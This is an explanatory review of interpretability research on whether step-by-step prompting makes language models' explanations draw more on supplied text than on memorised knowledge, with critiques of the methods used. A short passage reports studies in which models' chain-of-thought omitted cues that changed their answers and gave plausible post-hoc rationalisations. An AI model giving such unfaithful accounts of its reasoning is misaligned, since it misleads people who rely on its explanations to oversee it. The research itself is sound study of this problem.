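# Does chain-of-thought prompting make a language model's explanations more faithful to the context, and how do hallucinated explanations differ from grounded ones?

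## Explanations, supplied text and memorised knowledge

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. People often give it a document along with their question, such as search results, a contract, or a news story to check a claim against. Both the model's answer and its explanation of that answer can then draw on two sources, the document and what the model learned in training. Which source the explanation relies on matters to the reader. A fact-checker needs reasons that come from the supplied evidence, while a pupil whose textbook contains a misprint is better served by the model's general knowledge.

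Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tested three openly downloadable models to see whether asking a model to reason step by step makes its explanations draw more on the supplied text. They also tested whether explanations that the text does not support can be recognised from the numbers that the model computes while writing them. The answer was yes to both, although one of their four question sets was an exception to the first result.

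### One question, two sources

One example in their prompts illustrates the difficulty. The supplied text has one sentence describing the Daily Grind Cafe as a popular place to eat lunch out and another describing a potluck party, where everyone brings their own lunch to share. The question is which action can help a person save money, and the options are to stop eating at the cafe, to attend a potluck party, or "Unknown". The model has to give a one-word answer and an explanation.

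Neither sentence mentions money. To answer from the text, a model has to add something like the fact that a cafe meal costs more than food from home, which it can only have learned in training. Suppose it writes: "The Daily Grind Cafe is a place to eat out. Eating out costs more than bringing food from home. Someone who stops eating there will save money." The first sentence restates the text, and since the cafe is presumably fictional, the model could hardly have memorised it. The second appears nowhere in the text, and the third combines the first two.

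An explanation that recommended the potluck because guests bring their own food would be much harder to trace to its source. That fact is in the text, but it is almost certainly in the model's training data too, and the sentence would look the same either way. Islam and colleagues therefore use the model's internal numbers, rather than the wording, to estimate how much each source contributes as the model writes the explanation.

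A model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces an explanation one token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of processing stages called *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Islam and colleagues focus on, has 32 layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers called its *hidden state*. It computes this from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it. The top layer's hidden states determine which token is likely to come next.

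*Memorised knowledge*, also called parametric knowledge (PK), is what a model stored in its weights during training. The weights are numerical settings that stay fixed while the model answers. *Context knowledge* (CK) is the information in the text supplied with the question. An *explanation*, usually called a natural language explanation (NLE) in the literature, is text in which a model gives reasons for its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) groups the systems that write NLEs by whether they predict and then explain, explain and then predict, or learn to do both together. The order matters because a model that answers first cannot have used the explanation it writes afterwards.

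*Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking a model to work step by step before it answers. According to Sun, researchers introduced it mainly to raise accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and showing the model's reasoning is a secondary use. In the cafe example, the step-by-step prompt adds only one sentence to the ordinary prompt, "Give your answer by analyzing step by step." Both prompts ask for the explanation before the answer, so the comparison is narrower than one between reasoning and no reasoning. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o1, is trained to produce a long chain of reasoning without being asked. Islam and colleagues instead tested three models trained to follow instructions in general.

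### Support, truth and honesty

Writers use "faithful" in more than one sense, so it helps to distinguish three properties. An explanation is *grounded*, or context-faithful, if the supplied text supports it. It is *true* if it describes the world accurately. It is *honest* if the reasons it gives are the ones that led the model to its answer. Honesty in this sense does not require any intention on the model's part.

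Whether an explanation is grounded in the supplied text is separate from whether it is true. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked models whether fog is more likely to form in humid places such as marshes or dry ones such as deserts, and supplied a text with the false statement that fog is more likely in dry environments. A model that picks deserts and cites the text gives a grounded but false explanation, while one that picks marshes because fog needs moist air gives a true explanation that the text contradicts.

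For grounding, an explanation is *hallucinated* if it states something that the supplied text contradicts or does not support, so the true explanation is the hallucinated one. This strict definition also covers the sentence about the price of eating out in the cafe example, although nobody could answer the question without it. An explanation with fewer unsupported statements is therefore not always better. Islam and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a model should rely on the evidence when it checks a claim, and on its memorised knowledge when it answers a question that comes with a misleading text.

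A reader can't tell from either fog explanation whether it is honest. If the person asking had added "I'm fairly sure it's marshes" and this remark had swayed the model's choice, an explanation about moist air would be true and ungrounded, but also dishonest because it left out the remark. If the remark had favoured deserts instead, an explanation that cited the text would be dishonest for the same reason, although it would be grounded and false.

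Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) ran a real version of this kind of thought experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues in the prompt that pointed to a particular answer, such as its position among the options or an opinion the user had voiced. When a cue changed the model's answer, they checked whether the step-by-step reasoning mentioned it. Often the reasoning left out the cue and gave a plausible case for the answer the cue suggested, a pattern known as post-hoc rationalisation. This is a problem for treating chain-of-thought text as a record of how the model got to its answer, because a reader could not detect the omission from the text alone.

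Researchers have since built tests of faithfulness, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort into two families in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Tests of *contextual faithfulness* change the prompt or the written reasoning, for example by cutting the chain short, inserting a mistake, replacing the steps with dots, or rephrasing them. If the answer depends on the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should make the model less confident in that answer, while rephrasing it should change nothing. Tests of *parametric faithfulness* alter the weights so that the model unlearns the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then check whether the answer changes.

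The first of these names, "contextual faithfulness", is misleading. It refers to honesty, not support by the supplied text, so a chain of reasoning could ignore the document entirely and still score well. In the work of Islam and colleagues, "context-faithful" does mean supported by the text. The two papers use almost the same phrase with different meanings, even though Atanasova and Augenstein co-authored both.

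Sun and colleagues give an example of a failure of honesty. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, received the fact that rest is good for health and had to choose a strategy for improving one's health. It correctly chose a spa trip, but its reasoning was that spas are often about beauty treatments or stress relief, which might not amount to better health in general. That is an argument against the spa trip, so it can hardly have produced the choice. After the researchers trained the model for honesty, its reasoning tied the spa trip to the supplied fact about rest. Grounding and honesty are different properties, but this example shows that they can improve together.

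The training method, FaithMATE, is mainly a way to find out whether the tests agree. Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one test at a time and then scored them on the others. Training on a contextual test raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the parametric test raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Gains on one contextual test often failed to carry over to another. For example, models that had learned to react to inserted mistakes did worse on the rephrasing test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric training is the more dependable way to achieve general improvement. The two success rates are too close to support this conclusion well. Better evidence is that the parametric gains from contextual training varied widely, from under a quarter to more than four fifths of what direct training achieves.

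All these tests are proxies, since nobody can observe the model's true reasons and compare explanations with them. Sun lists some known weaknesses. Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete, and making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled material can also change the parametric score substantially. An experiment that finds explanations moving closer to the supplied text therefore shows a change in grounding, but not whether the explanations also reflect the model's true reasons more accurately.

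### Five ways in which text and memory can interact

How much an explanation should rely on the supplied text depends on how that text relates to what the model has memorised. Cheng and colleagues distinguish four relations, which Islam and colleagues adopt. The table below adds a fifth case, in which the answer follows neither the text nor the memorised knowledge. In every row, the model has memorised that the earth is spherical. The first four examples come from Cheng and colleagues.

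| Relation | Supplied text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The earth is spherical. | What shape is the earth? | Spherical |
| Complementary | Z-man was born on earth. | What shape is the planet on which Z-man was born? | Spherical, which takes both sources |
| Conflicting | The earth is flat. | What shape is the earth? | Flat from the text, spherical from memory |
| Irrelevant | The earth orbits the sun. | What shape is the earth? | Spherical, from memory alone |
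| Both ignored | The earth is spherical. | What shape is the earth? | A cube |

The cafe question is complementary, a label Cheng and colleagues give to a very similar question. Their text describes one lunch place that hands out coupons and another that charges for an expensive membership, and the model has to supply the knowledge that coupons save money.

The two studies assign the labels differently. Cheng and colleagues first asked each model for facts without any text, kept only those it got right, and then wrote texts that had the chosen relation to those facts. Islam and colleagues compared the model's answer from the text alone, its answer from memory alone, and its final answer when it could use both. If the first two agree, the case is supportive. If they differ, the case is conflicting when the final answer follows just one of them and complementary when it combines them. If the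 final answer comes from memory and the text is unrelated to it, the case is irrelevant. In both studies, the same question can get different labels for different models, because models differ in what they have memorised. For example, from the same collection of elementary science questions, Cheng and colleagues got 488 usable items for OpenAI's o1 and 351 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Supportive cases are easy for the model, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 93% of the single-fact questions of this type correctly. But the supplied text and the model's memorised knowledge lead to the same answer, so its output alone doesn't show which one it used. Cheng and colleagues left the type out of their main results for this reason. The potluck explanation raises the same problem.

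Complementary cases, in which the model must combine a text with its own knowledge, were surprisingly hard. Cheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative of the 8B model, about invented organisms that resemble real ones. With no text, the model chose "unknown" 24% of the time, since it could often guess from an organism's name. When the researchers supplied a text containing the half of the information it lacked, and told it to combine the text with its own knowledge, "unknown" rose to 63%. They then read 200 answers in which the model had gone wrong only after receiving the text. In 93.5% of them, it had relied on the text and the answer options without using its own knowledge, sometimes declaring the information insufficient. The instructions already ended with a request to think step by step, so the figures cannot show the effect of that request, but a model can evidently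 reason in steps and still rely too heavily on the text. When the researchers also wrote the memorised half into the prompt, "unknown" fell to 0.08%.

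## Separating memory from context inside the model

To measure how much an explanation draws on the model's memory and how much on the supplied text, researchers need to know which of the model's internal numbers reflect each source. Islam and colleagues look for two directions in the space of hidden states, one for memory and one for the text, and measure how far a token's hidden state extends along each. Their method builds on earlier work on a simpler problem, in which memory and the text give contradictory answers and the model must output one of them.

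### One direction for a choice between two answers

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a text such as "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital of France. They also instructed the model either to ignore the text or to use only the text. The correct answer is Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. Their measure, *pair accuracy*, is the percentage of text-and-question pairs for which the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always copies from the text or always answers from memory scores zero.

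The main set of questions, BaseFakepedia, covers 23 kinds of relation, such as citizenship and capital cities. For each question, a language model wrote a paragraph supporting a false answer, such as one describing Bamako as the capital of Lima. After training on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached a pair accuracy of about 90% on new ones. With ten worked examples in the prompt and no training, it reached about 88%. The trained model did slightly worse on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and much worse on arithmetic puzzles.

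Minder and colleagues then used *activation patching* to find where in the model the choice happens. They ran the model twice on the same text and question, once with each instruction. During the second run, they replaced some of the internal numbers at chosen layers with those from the first. If the model then gives the first run's answer, those layers must carry information about the instruction, since nothing else in the prompts differs.

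They patched only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and only the output of *attention*, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Even so, a model with 32 layers has more than four billion combinations of layers to patch. Their search therefore adds layers from the bottom up until the first run's answer becomes highly probable at some layer. It then drops the lowest layers that don't matter and adds any late layer that suppresses the answer again. To see which answer is forming at intermediate layers, they used Patchscopes, a technique in which the model translates an intermediate hidden state into words.

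In the trained Llama model, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from the remembered one to the text's, or the reverse. These layers seem to set a kind of switch that later layers read. They probably don't deliver the answer itself, because the text's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. Further patching experiments traced the remembered answer mainly to layers 13 to 18 and the text's answer mainly to layers 24 to 28, though layer 24 contributed to both.

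The next step was to find the switch. One can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A *direction* is an arrow of length 1 in that space, and the *projection* of a hidden state on a direction is how far the state extends along the arrow. Multiplying each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives the projection. For example, the state (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 on the direction (0.8, 0.6).

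Minder and colleagues learned a single direction in the model's activations at layer 16. They took two runs of the model and replaced the second run's projection on a candidate direction with the first run's, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They adjusted the direction until this replacement alone made the model give the first run's answer.

To test the direction, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the projection by hand, to +6 for the text and −6 for memory. The trained model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, against 95% with written instructions. Using the same direction, the version of Llama not trained on the task reached 73%, far more than with written instructions. The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 0% unless the prompt contained worked examples. Across the versions of Llama, the gap between the average projections under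 the two instructions correlated at 0.908 with pair accuracy, so versions that were better at the task tended to separate the two instructions more clearly along this direction.

Similar directions also turned up in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. This is good evidence that a single direction can control a choice between two ready-made answers, but weaker evidence about explanations. Minder and colleagues note that the direction works best when the model can copy its answer straight from the text, and the context and the model's memory conflict in every item of their task.

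### Three instructions and two directions

An explanation can use memory and context at once, as the one about the cafe does. A single scale from memory to context has no obvious place for such an explanation, so Islam and colleagues learn a *memory direction* and a *context direction*.

Each prompt has three versions, which tell the model to ignore the text, to consider only the text, or simply to consider the text. The answer to the first counts as the memory answer, the second as the text answer, and the third as the model's final answer. All three versions contain the text and open with a general request to answer "considering the provided context". The model therefore produces its memory answer with the text in its prompt and contradictory instructions about whether to use it. In the cafe example, the answer options also mention the cafe and the potluck party, so even a model that ignored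 the text would get some of its content from the options.

Islam and colleagues then used activation patching to select the layers. They patched between the "consider" run and each of the other two, and kept the layers where the relevant answer's probability reached a set threshold. The thresholds varied by model and by source, from 0.60 for Llama's text answers to 0.85 for Gemma's. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they selected layers 13 to 18 of Llama for memory and layers 15 to 17 for the text.

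Patching for memory also raised the answer's probability more than patching for the text did. Islam and colleagues conclude that Llama relies more on memory for these questions. This inference is weak because patching can raise an answer's probability more when the answer was unlikely to begin with.

To learn the directions, they take the last token's hidden state from the "consider" run. They replace its projection on the memory direction with the projection from the "ignore" run, and adjust the direction so that the model gives the memory answer. In the same way, they replace the projection on the context direction with the one from the "only" run, and adjust that direction so that the model gives the text answer. They keep the two directions perpendicular and of length 1 throughout.

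When the text and the model's memory agree, the model already gives the required answer before any replacement. These examples can contribute little to learning the directions, so the directions must depend mainly on questions where the text and memory lead to different answers.

Islam and colleagues learned the directions on OpenBookQA and applied them unchanged to all four question sets. They also applied the directions to every token of an explanation, although they had learned them from prompts that require a one-word answer. The method thus assumes that a direction that controls which answer the model chooses also tracks its use of memory or context in the middle of a sentence.

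The last step is to turn the projections into shares. Let *p* be the size of a hidden state's projection on the memory direction and *c* the size of its projection on the context direction, both without their signs. Then:

memory share = *p* / (*p* + *c*)

context share = *c* / (*p* + *c*)

A token with a memory projection of 3 and a context projection of 1 has a memory share of 0.75 and a context share of 0.25. Islam and colleagues repeat the calculation for each token, so they can follow the balance through an explanation or compare it between ordinary and step-by-step prompts.

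### Why one projection cannot recover two contributions

Islam and colleagues support the move to two directions with a short proof. Suppose a hidden state contains *c* units along a context direction and *p* units along a memory direction, that these two directions are perpendicular, and that everything else in the hidden state is perpendicular to both. A researcher who measures the projection on just one direction gets a single reading:

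reading = *a* × *c* + *b* × *p*

Here *a* and *b* are fixed numbers that say how closely the researcher's direction lines up with the context direction and with the memory direction. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8, a reading of 4 fits all of these cases:

| Context contribution (*c*) | Memory contribution (*p*) | Reading | Memory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 + 1.6 = 4 | 0.33 |
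| 6 | 0.5 | 3.6 + 0.4 = 4 | 0.08 |

The same reading could come from a hidden state that draws entirely on memory or from one that draws almost entirely on the text. Infinitely many combinations of *c* and *p* give the same reading, because if *c* goes up by any amount *d* and *p* goes down by (*a*/*b*) × *d*, the first part of the reading rises by *a* × *d* and the second falls by the same amount. When *b* is zero, a change in *p* can't offset a change in *c*, but the reading then depends on *c* alone and gives no information about *p*.

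The projection on the context direction is exactly *c*, because the memory direction and everything else are perpendicular to it and add nothing. Likewise, the projection on the memory direction is exactly *p*.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the hidden state contains one context direction and one memory direction whose contributions add together, and it cannot establish that any real model works this way. If memory used several directions, two projections would be insufficient, just as one is in the table. The proof also does not contradict Minder and colleagues, who used their direction to locate and flip a choice and did not claim that it measured two separate amounts.

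### What the shares respond to

If the two directions track what their names suggest, the projections should change when a researcher adds or removes the text. Islam and colleagues tested this with no text, with the first 50 tokens of the text, and with the full text. They report the projections, from which the memory shares follow:

| Text supplied | Memory projection | Context projection | Memory share |
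|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Full text | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The context projection rises at each step, as expected. This is the most useful of the checks because it gives evidence about what the context direction represents.

The memory projection is harder to interpret because it drops when the model gets part of the text, but is slightly higher with the full text than with no text. The fall in the memory share from 0.77 to 0.49 therefore comes entirely from the larger context projection, and a lower share does not show that a model uses its memory less. Islam and colleagues suggest that a full text leads the model to use both sources, which is plausible for questions where the two support or complete each other.

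The first row also shows a context share of 0.23 without any text, so the context direction must respond to something else too, perhaps the question. A share of 0.23 in another experiment would therefore not be evidence that a quarter of the explanation came from the text. Comparing shares between two prompts for the same questions is safer, because anything else the direction responds to is more likely to affect both prompts equally.

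Dividing by the sum keeps the shares the same if the hidden state simply becomes larger overall, because both projections grow in proportion. But the two shares always add up to 1, so each one determines the other, and projections of 2 and 2 give the same shares as projections of 0.1 and 0.1. Reporting only the shares therefore loses part of the benefit of the second direction, which lets researchers measure the sources separately.

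Leaving out the sign loses information too. Minder and colleagues made Llama follow the text with a setting of +6 and its memory with −6, so only the sign distinguished the two settings. Similarly, a hidden state with a context projection of −2 gets the same context share as one with +2, although the first might be pushing the model away from the text's answer. Ignoring the sign is practical because a memory projection of 2 and a context projection of −2 would otherwise add up to zero and leave the shares undefined. Reporting the signed projections alongside the shares would avoid losing the information.

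### Testing the evidence for two directions

Islam and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that one direction is too few. For the first, they projected the hidden states of the models' answers onto a single direction of the kind Minder and colleagues had learned. The projections averaged close to zero for every relation between text and memory, in all four question sets. They conclude that the single direction misses most of what distinguishes the relations.

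An average projection near zero is weak evidence that the direction fails to separate the two kinds of answer. If half the answers were of one kind and projected to +6, and the other half projected to −6, the direction would separate them perfectly and the average would still be zero. This matters most for the conflicting cases, which by definition include both answers that follow the text and answers that follow memory. Showing that the direction fails would require comparing the projections of these two groups and finding that they overlap.

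The second measurement is *explained variance*, the percentage of the variation in a set of hidden states that a given number of directions captures. Islam and colleagues report that two directions capture practically all of it in every model and question set. Taken literally, this would mean that the answers' hidden states lie almost entirely in a plane, which would be surprising because they also have to represent which answer the model is about to give.

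The formula for explained variance may be part of the explanation. Researchers put the hidden states in a table, *H*, with one row for each answer, and calculate its *singular values*, which measure how far the data extend along a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. They usually then divide the sum of the squares of the first one or two values by the sum of the squares of all of them.

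The formula that Islam and colleagues print starts from *HH*ᵀ instead, which is *H* multiplied by a copy of itself with rows and columns swapped. The singular values of *HH*ᵀ are already the squares of those of *H*. Squaring them again gives fourth powers, which exaggerate the largest directions. Suppose the singular values of *H* are 10, 5, 2 and 1:

| Formula | One direction | Two directions |
|---|---|---|
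| Usual, with squares | 100 / 130 = 77% | 125 / 130 = 96% |
| As printed, with fourth powers | 10,000 / 10,642 = 94% | 10,625 / 10,642 = 99.8% |

If the calculations followed the printed formula, a figure close to 100% for two directions is much less impressive than it looks. The formula also doesn't subtract the average hidden state, so the largest direction may mostly reflect what all the answers have in common.

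Even a corrected figure would not settle the matter, because explained variance describes the directions along which hidden states differ most, whether because of wording, answer type or something else. These may not be the memory and context directions that Islam and colleagues learned. A more relevant test would be whether two learned directions predict or change the model's answers better than one, and whether adding a third helps further.

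Islam and colleagues also report an average overlap of 0.00 between the memory and context directions when both are learned repeatedly from different samples. They take this as evidence that the two can be separated. But the method keeps the directions perpendicular throughout, so the overlap would be zero whatever the model did.

Forcing the two directions to be at right angles could also distort the shares. Suppose the true directions are 60 degrees apart, and the method finds the memory direction exactly but places the context direction at a right angle to it. A hidden state containing two units of context knowledge and nothing from memory would then have a memory projection of 1 and a context projection of about 1.7. Its memory share would be 0.37 instead of 0.

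The other robustness checks show that the results are stable. Patching accuracy varied only between 0.82 and 0.87 across layers 13 to 18 of Llama, with the best result at layer 17, so the choice of layer makes little difference. When Islam and colleagues relearned the directions from different samples of StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several unstated steps, the results had an average similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical. They also changed the wording of the prompts and learned the directions again:

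| Change to the prompt | Same answer as before | Similarity of the learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 92% | 0.95 |
| Synonyms | 88% | 0.93 |
| Different word order | 85% | 0.89 |

This makes it unlikely that the directions are accidents of one layer, sample or phrasing, but it doesn't establish what they represent. A direction that tracked the instruction to ignore the text, and had little to do with recalling facts, could be just as stable.

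### Separate subspaces found without labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) provides independent evidence that does not rely on such instructions. It divides a model's hidden states into *subspaces*, which are groups of perpendicular directions, without specifying what to look for.

Their method rotates the space and divides it into subspaces so that, within each one, every hidden state lies close to at least one other. A subspace that encodes a single variable, such as the previous word, should contain one cluster for each value of that variable. A subspace that encodes two unrelated variables has to hold every combination of their values, so its points should lie further apart. When two subspaces still share too much information, the method merges them.

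Huang and Hahn used false statements about Nobel laureates to test whether memory and context end up in different subspaces. A typical prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then repeats his name in an unfinished sentence about the prize. A model can complete the sentence with "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the text. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 552 laureates whose prizes it had memorized. Without intervention, it copied the prize from the text about 60% of the time.

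They also wrote two altered versions of each prompt. The first replaces both mentions of the laureate with an invented name, so the model has no stored facts about the person but can still copy from the text. The second replaces only the first mention, so the text no longer has any information about the laureate but the model can still use its memory. Huang and Hahn then patched one subspace at a time, copying its values from an altered run into the original run.

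One subspace, with 256 of the model's 1,536 dimensions, affected only the use of memory. Copying it from the run with nothing to remember made the model follow the text every time, while copying it from the run with the irrelevant text changed nothing. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the text. When the researchers divided the space at random or by standard statistical methods, the parts that affected the use of one source tended to affect the use of the other too. They found a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B, using 719 laureates.

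Huang and Hahn also examined the contents of the memory-related subspaces. After a first name alone, the 256-dimensional subspace held little more than the fact that the word was part of a person's name. Once enough of the name had appeared to identify someone, it held facts about that person, for example that they were an economist. A second subspace held facts about the last person the model had recognised, even at later words such as "Prize". They suggest that the model retrieves a fact in the first subspace and then passes it to other tokens through the second, though they have not tested this rigorously.

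They claim only that the subspaces "mediate" the use of memory and text, which is weaker than claiming that the subspaces store the two kinds of knowledge. A subspace could matter because it holds the name the model uses to look up a fact, or a signal that the name has appeared before. The separation may also exist only in the middle layers, before the model has selected an answer.

Huang and Hahn also guided the search somewhat by choosing the layers after preliminary patching experiments and selecting the best of several ways of dividing the space. Their method also requires the subspaces to be perpendicular, but it does not require one to affect only memory and another only the text.

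These results support the assumption that a model can handle memory and text in separate parts of its hidden states. They give less support to the assumption that one direction is enough for each, since the subspaces had 256 and 64 dimensions and memory involved at least two subspaces. The two directions Islam and colleagues learned may therefore capture only part of each source's influence.

The results are also compatible with the single direction that Minder and colleagues found. A model could use many dimensions to represent the remembered answer and the answer in the text, and one direction to select between them.

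## What a step-by-step prompt changes inside the model

Islam and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with a step-by-step one, using their memory and context directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the step-by-step prompt lowered the memory projection on three of the four question sets and left the context projection about the same. This does not show that explanations shifted towards the text, because the context projection did not grow and the measurement covers only the final answer.

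### The balance under an ordinary prompt

The three models are instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Two of the four question sets are BaseFakepedia and MultihopFakepedia, a variant whose questions take an extra step of reasoning. The other two, OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, depend more on general knowledge. A typical StrategyQA question is whether Aristotle used a laptop. Answering it requires working out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

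Llama's answers had the larger context share on both Fakepedia sets and the larger memory share on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. This fits the design of the questions. A false answer about someone's citizenship almost certainly comes from the made-up paragraph that supports it, while OpenBookQA questions such as the one about the cafe also require general knowledge.

Both Fakepedia sets also contain more conflicting cases than cases of any other kind. Islam and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on the text when text and memory conflict, and more on memory when they agree. Comparing question sets supports this only weakly, because the sets also differ in topics, texts and question form, any of which could affect the shares. Comparing conflicting and supportive cases within one set would be more informative.

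The shares also change during an explanation. On all four sets, most of Llama's explanations began with a larger context share, then drew on both sources, with memory slightly ahead. An explanation like the one about the cafe could produce this pattern because it restates the text before adding a fact the text leaves out. The output format may also contribute. The prompt asks for JSON, which puts labelled fields inside curly brackets, so a response opens with a bracket and the label "explanation", neither of which expresses knowledge from either source.

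The balance fluctuated more in longer explanations. Islam and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, which take more steps and make the model reconcile its two sources repeatedly. They also found that longer explanations had higher *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token.

The fluctuation could also be a statistical effect. Few explanations are very long, so the average at later tokens includes fewer of them. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so if 400 explanations reach the 50th token and four reach the 200th, the average will vary about ten times as much at the 200th, even if each explanation is equally steady throughout. Comparing long and short explanations at the same early tokens would help to tell the two causes apart.

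### The effect of one added sentence

Both the ordinary and the step-by-step prompt forbid any output outside the JSON object, so the model has to put any steps it writes down in the explanation itself. A model that is already explaining its answer may well do so in steps without being asked, which would make the difference between the prompts small.

The position of the added sentence could weaken it further. In the template that Islam and colleagues print, "Give your answer by analyzing step by step" comes after the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model might treat the sentence as its own text rather than a request from the user.

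At the answer token, after the explanation is complete, the step-by-step prompt lowered the memory projection of Llama's hidden state on BaseFakepedia, MultihopFakepedia and StrategyQA, but not on OpenBookQA. The context projection stayed about the same on all four datasets.

A lower memory projection is enough to raise the context share, which is the context projection divided by the sum of both. The numbers in this table are an illustration and do not come from the experiment:

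| Case | Memory projection | Context projection | Context share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.46 |
| Only memory changes | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| Only context changes | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| Both fall | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

The context share rises from 0.46 to 0.51 in each case, so context comes to outweigh memory. But the context projection grows only in the row where context alone changes, and it shrinks by a third when both fall. The experiment resembles the row where only memory changes. Someone who saw only the shares could easily conclude that the prompt had made the model use the text more.

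A model that relies less on memory could still be better for a reader who wants an explanation without outside claims, because it would make fewer statements that the text doesn't support. But it would be no better at finding the relevant sentence in the text, or at noticing one it had overlooked.

### Why the answer token is a poor guide to the explanation

The model may base its one-word answer mostly on the explanation it has just written. In the cafe example, once the model has written that eating out costs more than bringing food from home, it has less need to recall that fact when it answers. The memory projection at the answer token could then fall even though the explanation relies on memory at least as much as before.

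Both prompts put an explanation before the answer, so this can account for the difference only if step-by-step explanations spell out more of the recalled facts. That is plausible, because much of working step by step is spelling out intermediate facts. Islam and colleagues had already followed the projections through every token of the explanations, and doing the same under both prompts would show whether memory use fell throughout the response or only at the end.

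The prompt may also change which answer the model gives. For example, Llama might answer a Fakepedia question from memory under the ordinary prompt but from the text under the step-by-step prompt. A difference between the hidden states of the two answer tokens could then reflect the different words as much as how the model reached them. Separating the questions where the answer changed from those where it didn't would help distinguish these effects.

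The size of the effect is uncertain too. Islam and colleagues chart the comparison for one model, Llama, without a significance test. The model answers every question under both prompts, so they could subtract one projection from the other for each question and test whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. They could also run the comparison on Gemma and Mistral, which they used elsewhere in the study.

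The two directions were learned on OpenBookQA, the only set on which the memory projection did not fall, so the directions should fit the hidden states best there. On the other three sets, the fall might reflect something else that differs between the prompts, such as the length of the explanation.

The exception could also be real. Many OpenBookQA questions need a fact that the text leaves out, so a model that stopped using its memory could not answer them. StrategyQA counts against this explanation, because its questions also depend on recalled facts, yet the memory projection fell there. Repeating the comparison with the directions that Islam and colleagues relearned from StrategyQA would show whether the result depends on which dataset the directions came from.

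### How the claim changed between versions

The paper's three versions differ more in how they describe the step-by-step result than in the result itself. The first abstract says that chain-of-thought prompting "shifts generated NLEs toward CK by reducing PK reliance". Later abstracts omit this claim. The paragraph that reports the result hardly changes between versions. It says that when the model generates its answer, context alignment is similar under both prompts, and memory alignment is lower with chain-of-thought on every dataset except OpenBookQA. The latest version's conclusion still makes the claim about explanations.

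The wording of the first abstract goes beyond what the experiment measured. It refers to explanations, but the experiment compares answer tokens. It also describes a move toward context, although the context projection stayed level. "Toward CK" is defensible if it refers to shares, since a lower memory share means a higher context share, but a reader would probably take it to mean that explanations use the supplied text more.

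The first two versions also claimed that the model represents step-by-step reasoning in a separate low-rank subspace, meaning one with few directions, that lies close to the context direction. According to the first version's discussion, this clarifies why step-by-step prompting "enhances contextual grounding without fully suppressing PK influence". Neither version reports an experiment that looks for such a subspace. One way to look for it would be to run the same questions with and without the step-by-step sentence, learn the directions that account for the difference, and measure their angle to the context direction. The latest version omits the claim.

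### Attention to the text as reasoning grows longer

Other researchers have studied the same question by measuring how much attention a model gives to earlier tokens. A layer has several attention units, or *heads*. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on the model's own output leaves less for the text it was given. Attention weights show which earlier tokens the model is reading, but not how much it recalls from memory.

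If a step-by-step prompt makes explanations longer, the added tokens alone should reduce attention to the supplied text. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows that when a head spreads its weight evenly, the prompt's share shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the total number of tokens so far. A prompt of 200 tokens would then receive 80% of the weight after 50 tokens of reasoning and 20% after 800.

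Real models don't spread their attention evenly, but measurements show a similar decline. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tracked attention in models that reason about a supplied image. On all four sets of questions, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising and dominated the middle and late steps. Similarly, the context share is larger at the start of Llama's explanations, though an image differs from a passage of text in many ways.

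Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied which parts of the preceding text the final answer attends to in three small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. In 100 mathematics problems per model, the answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning and relatively little to the question and instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions may have received little attention because they were short and far from the answer.

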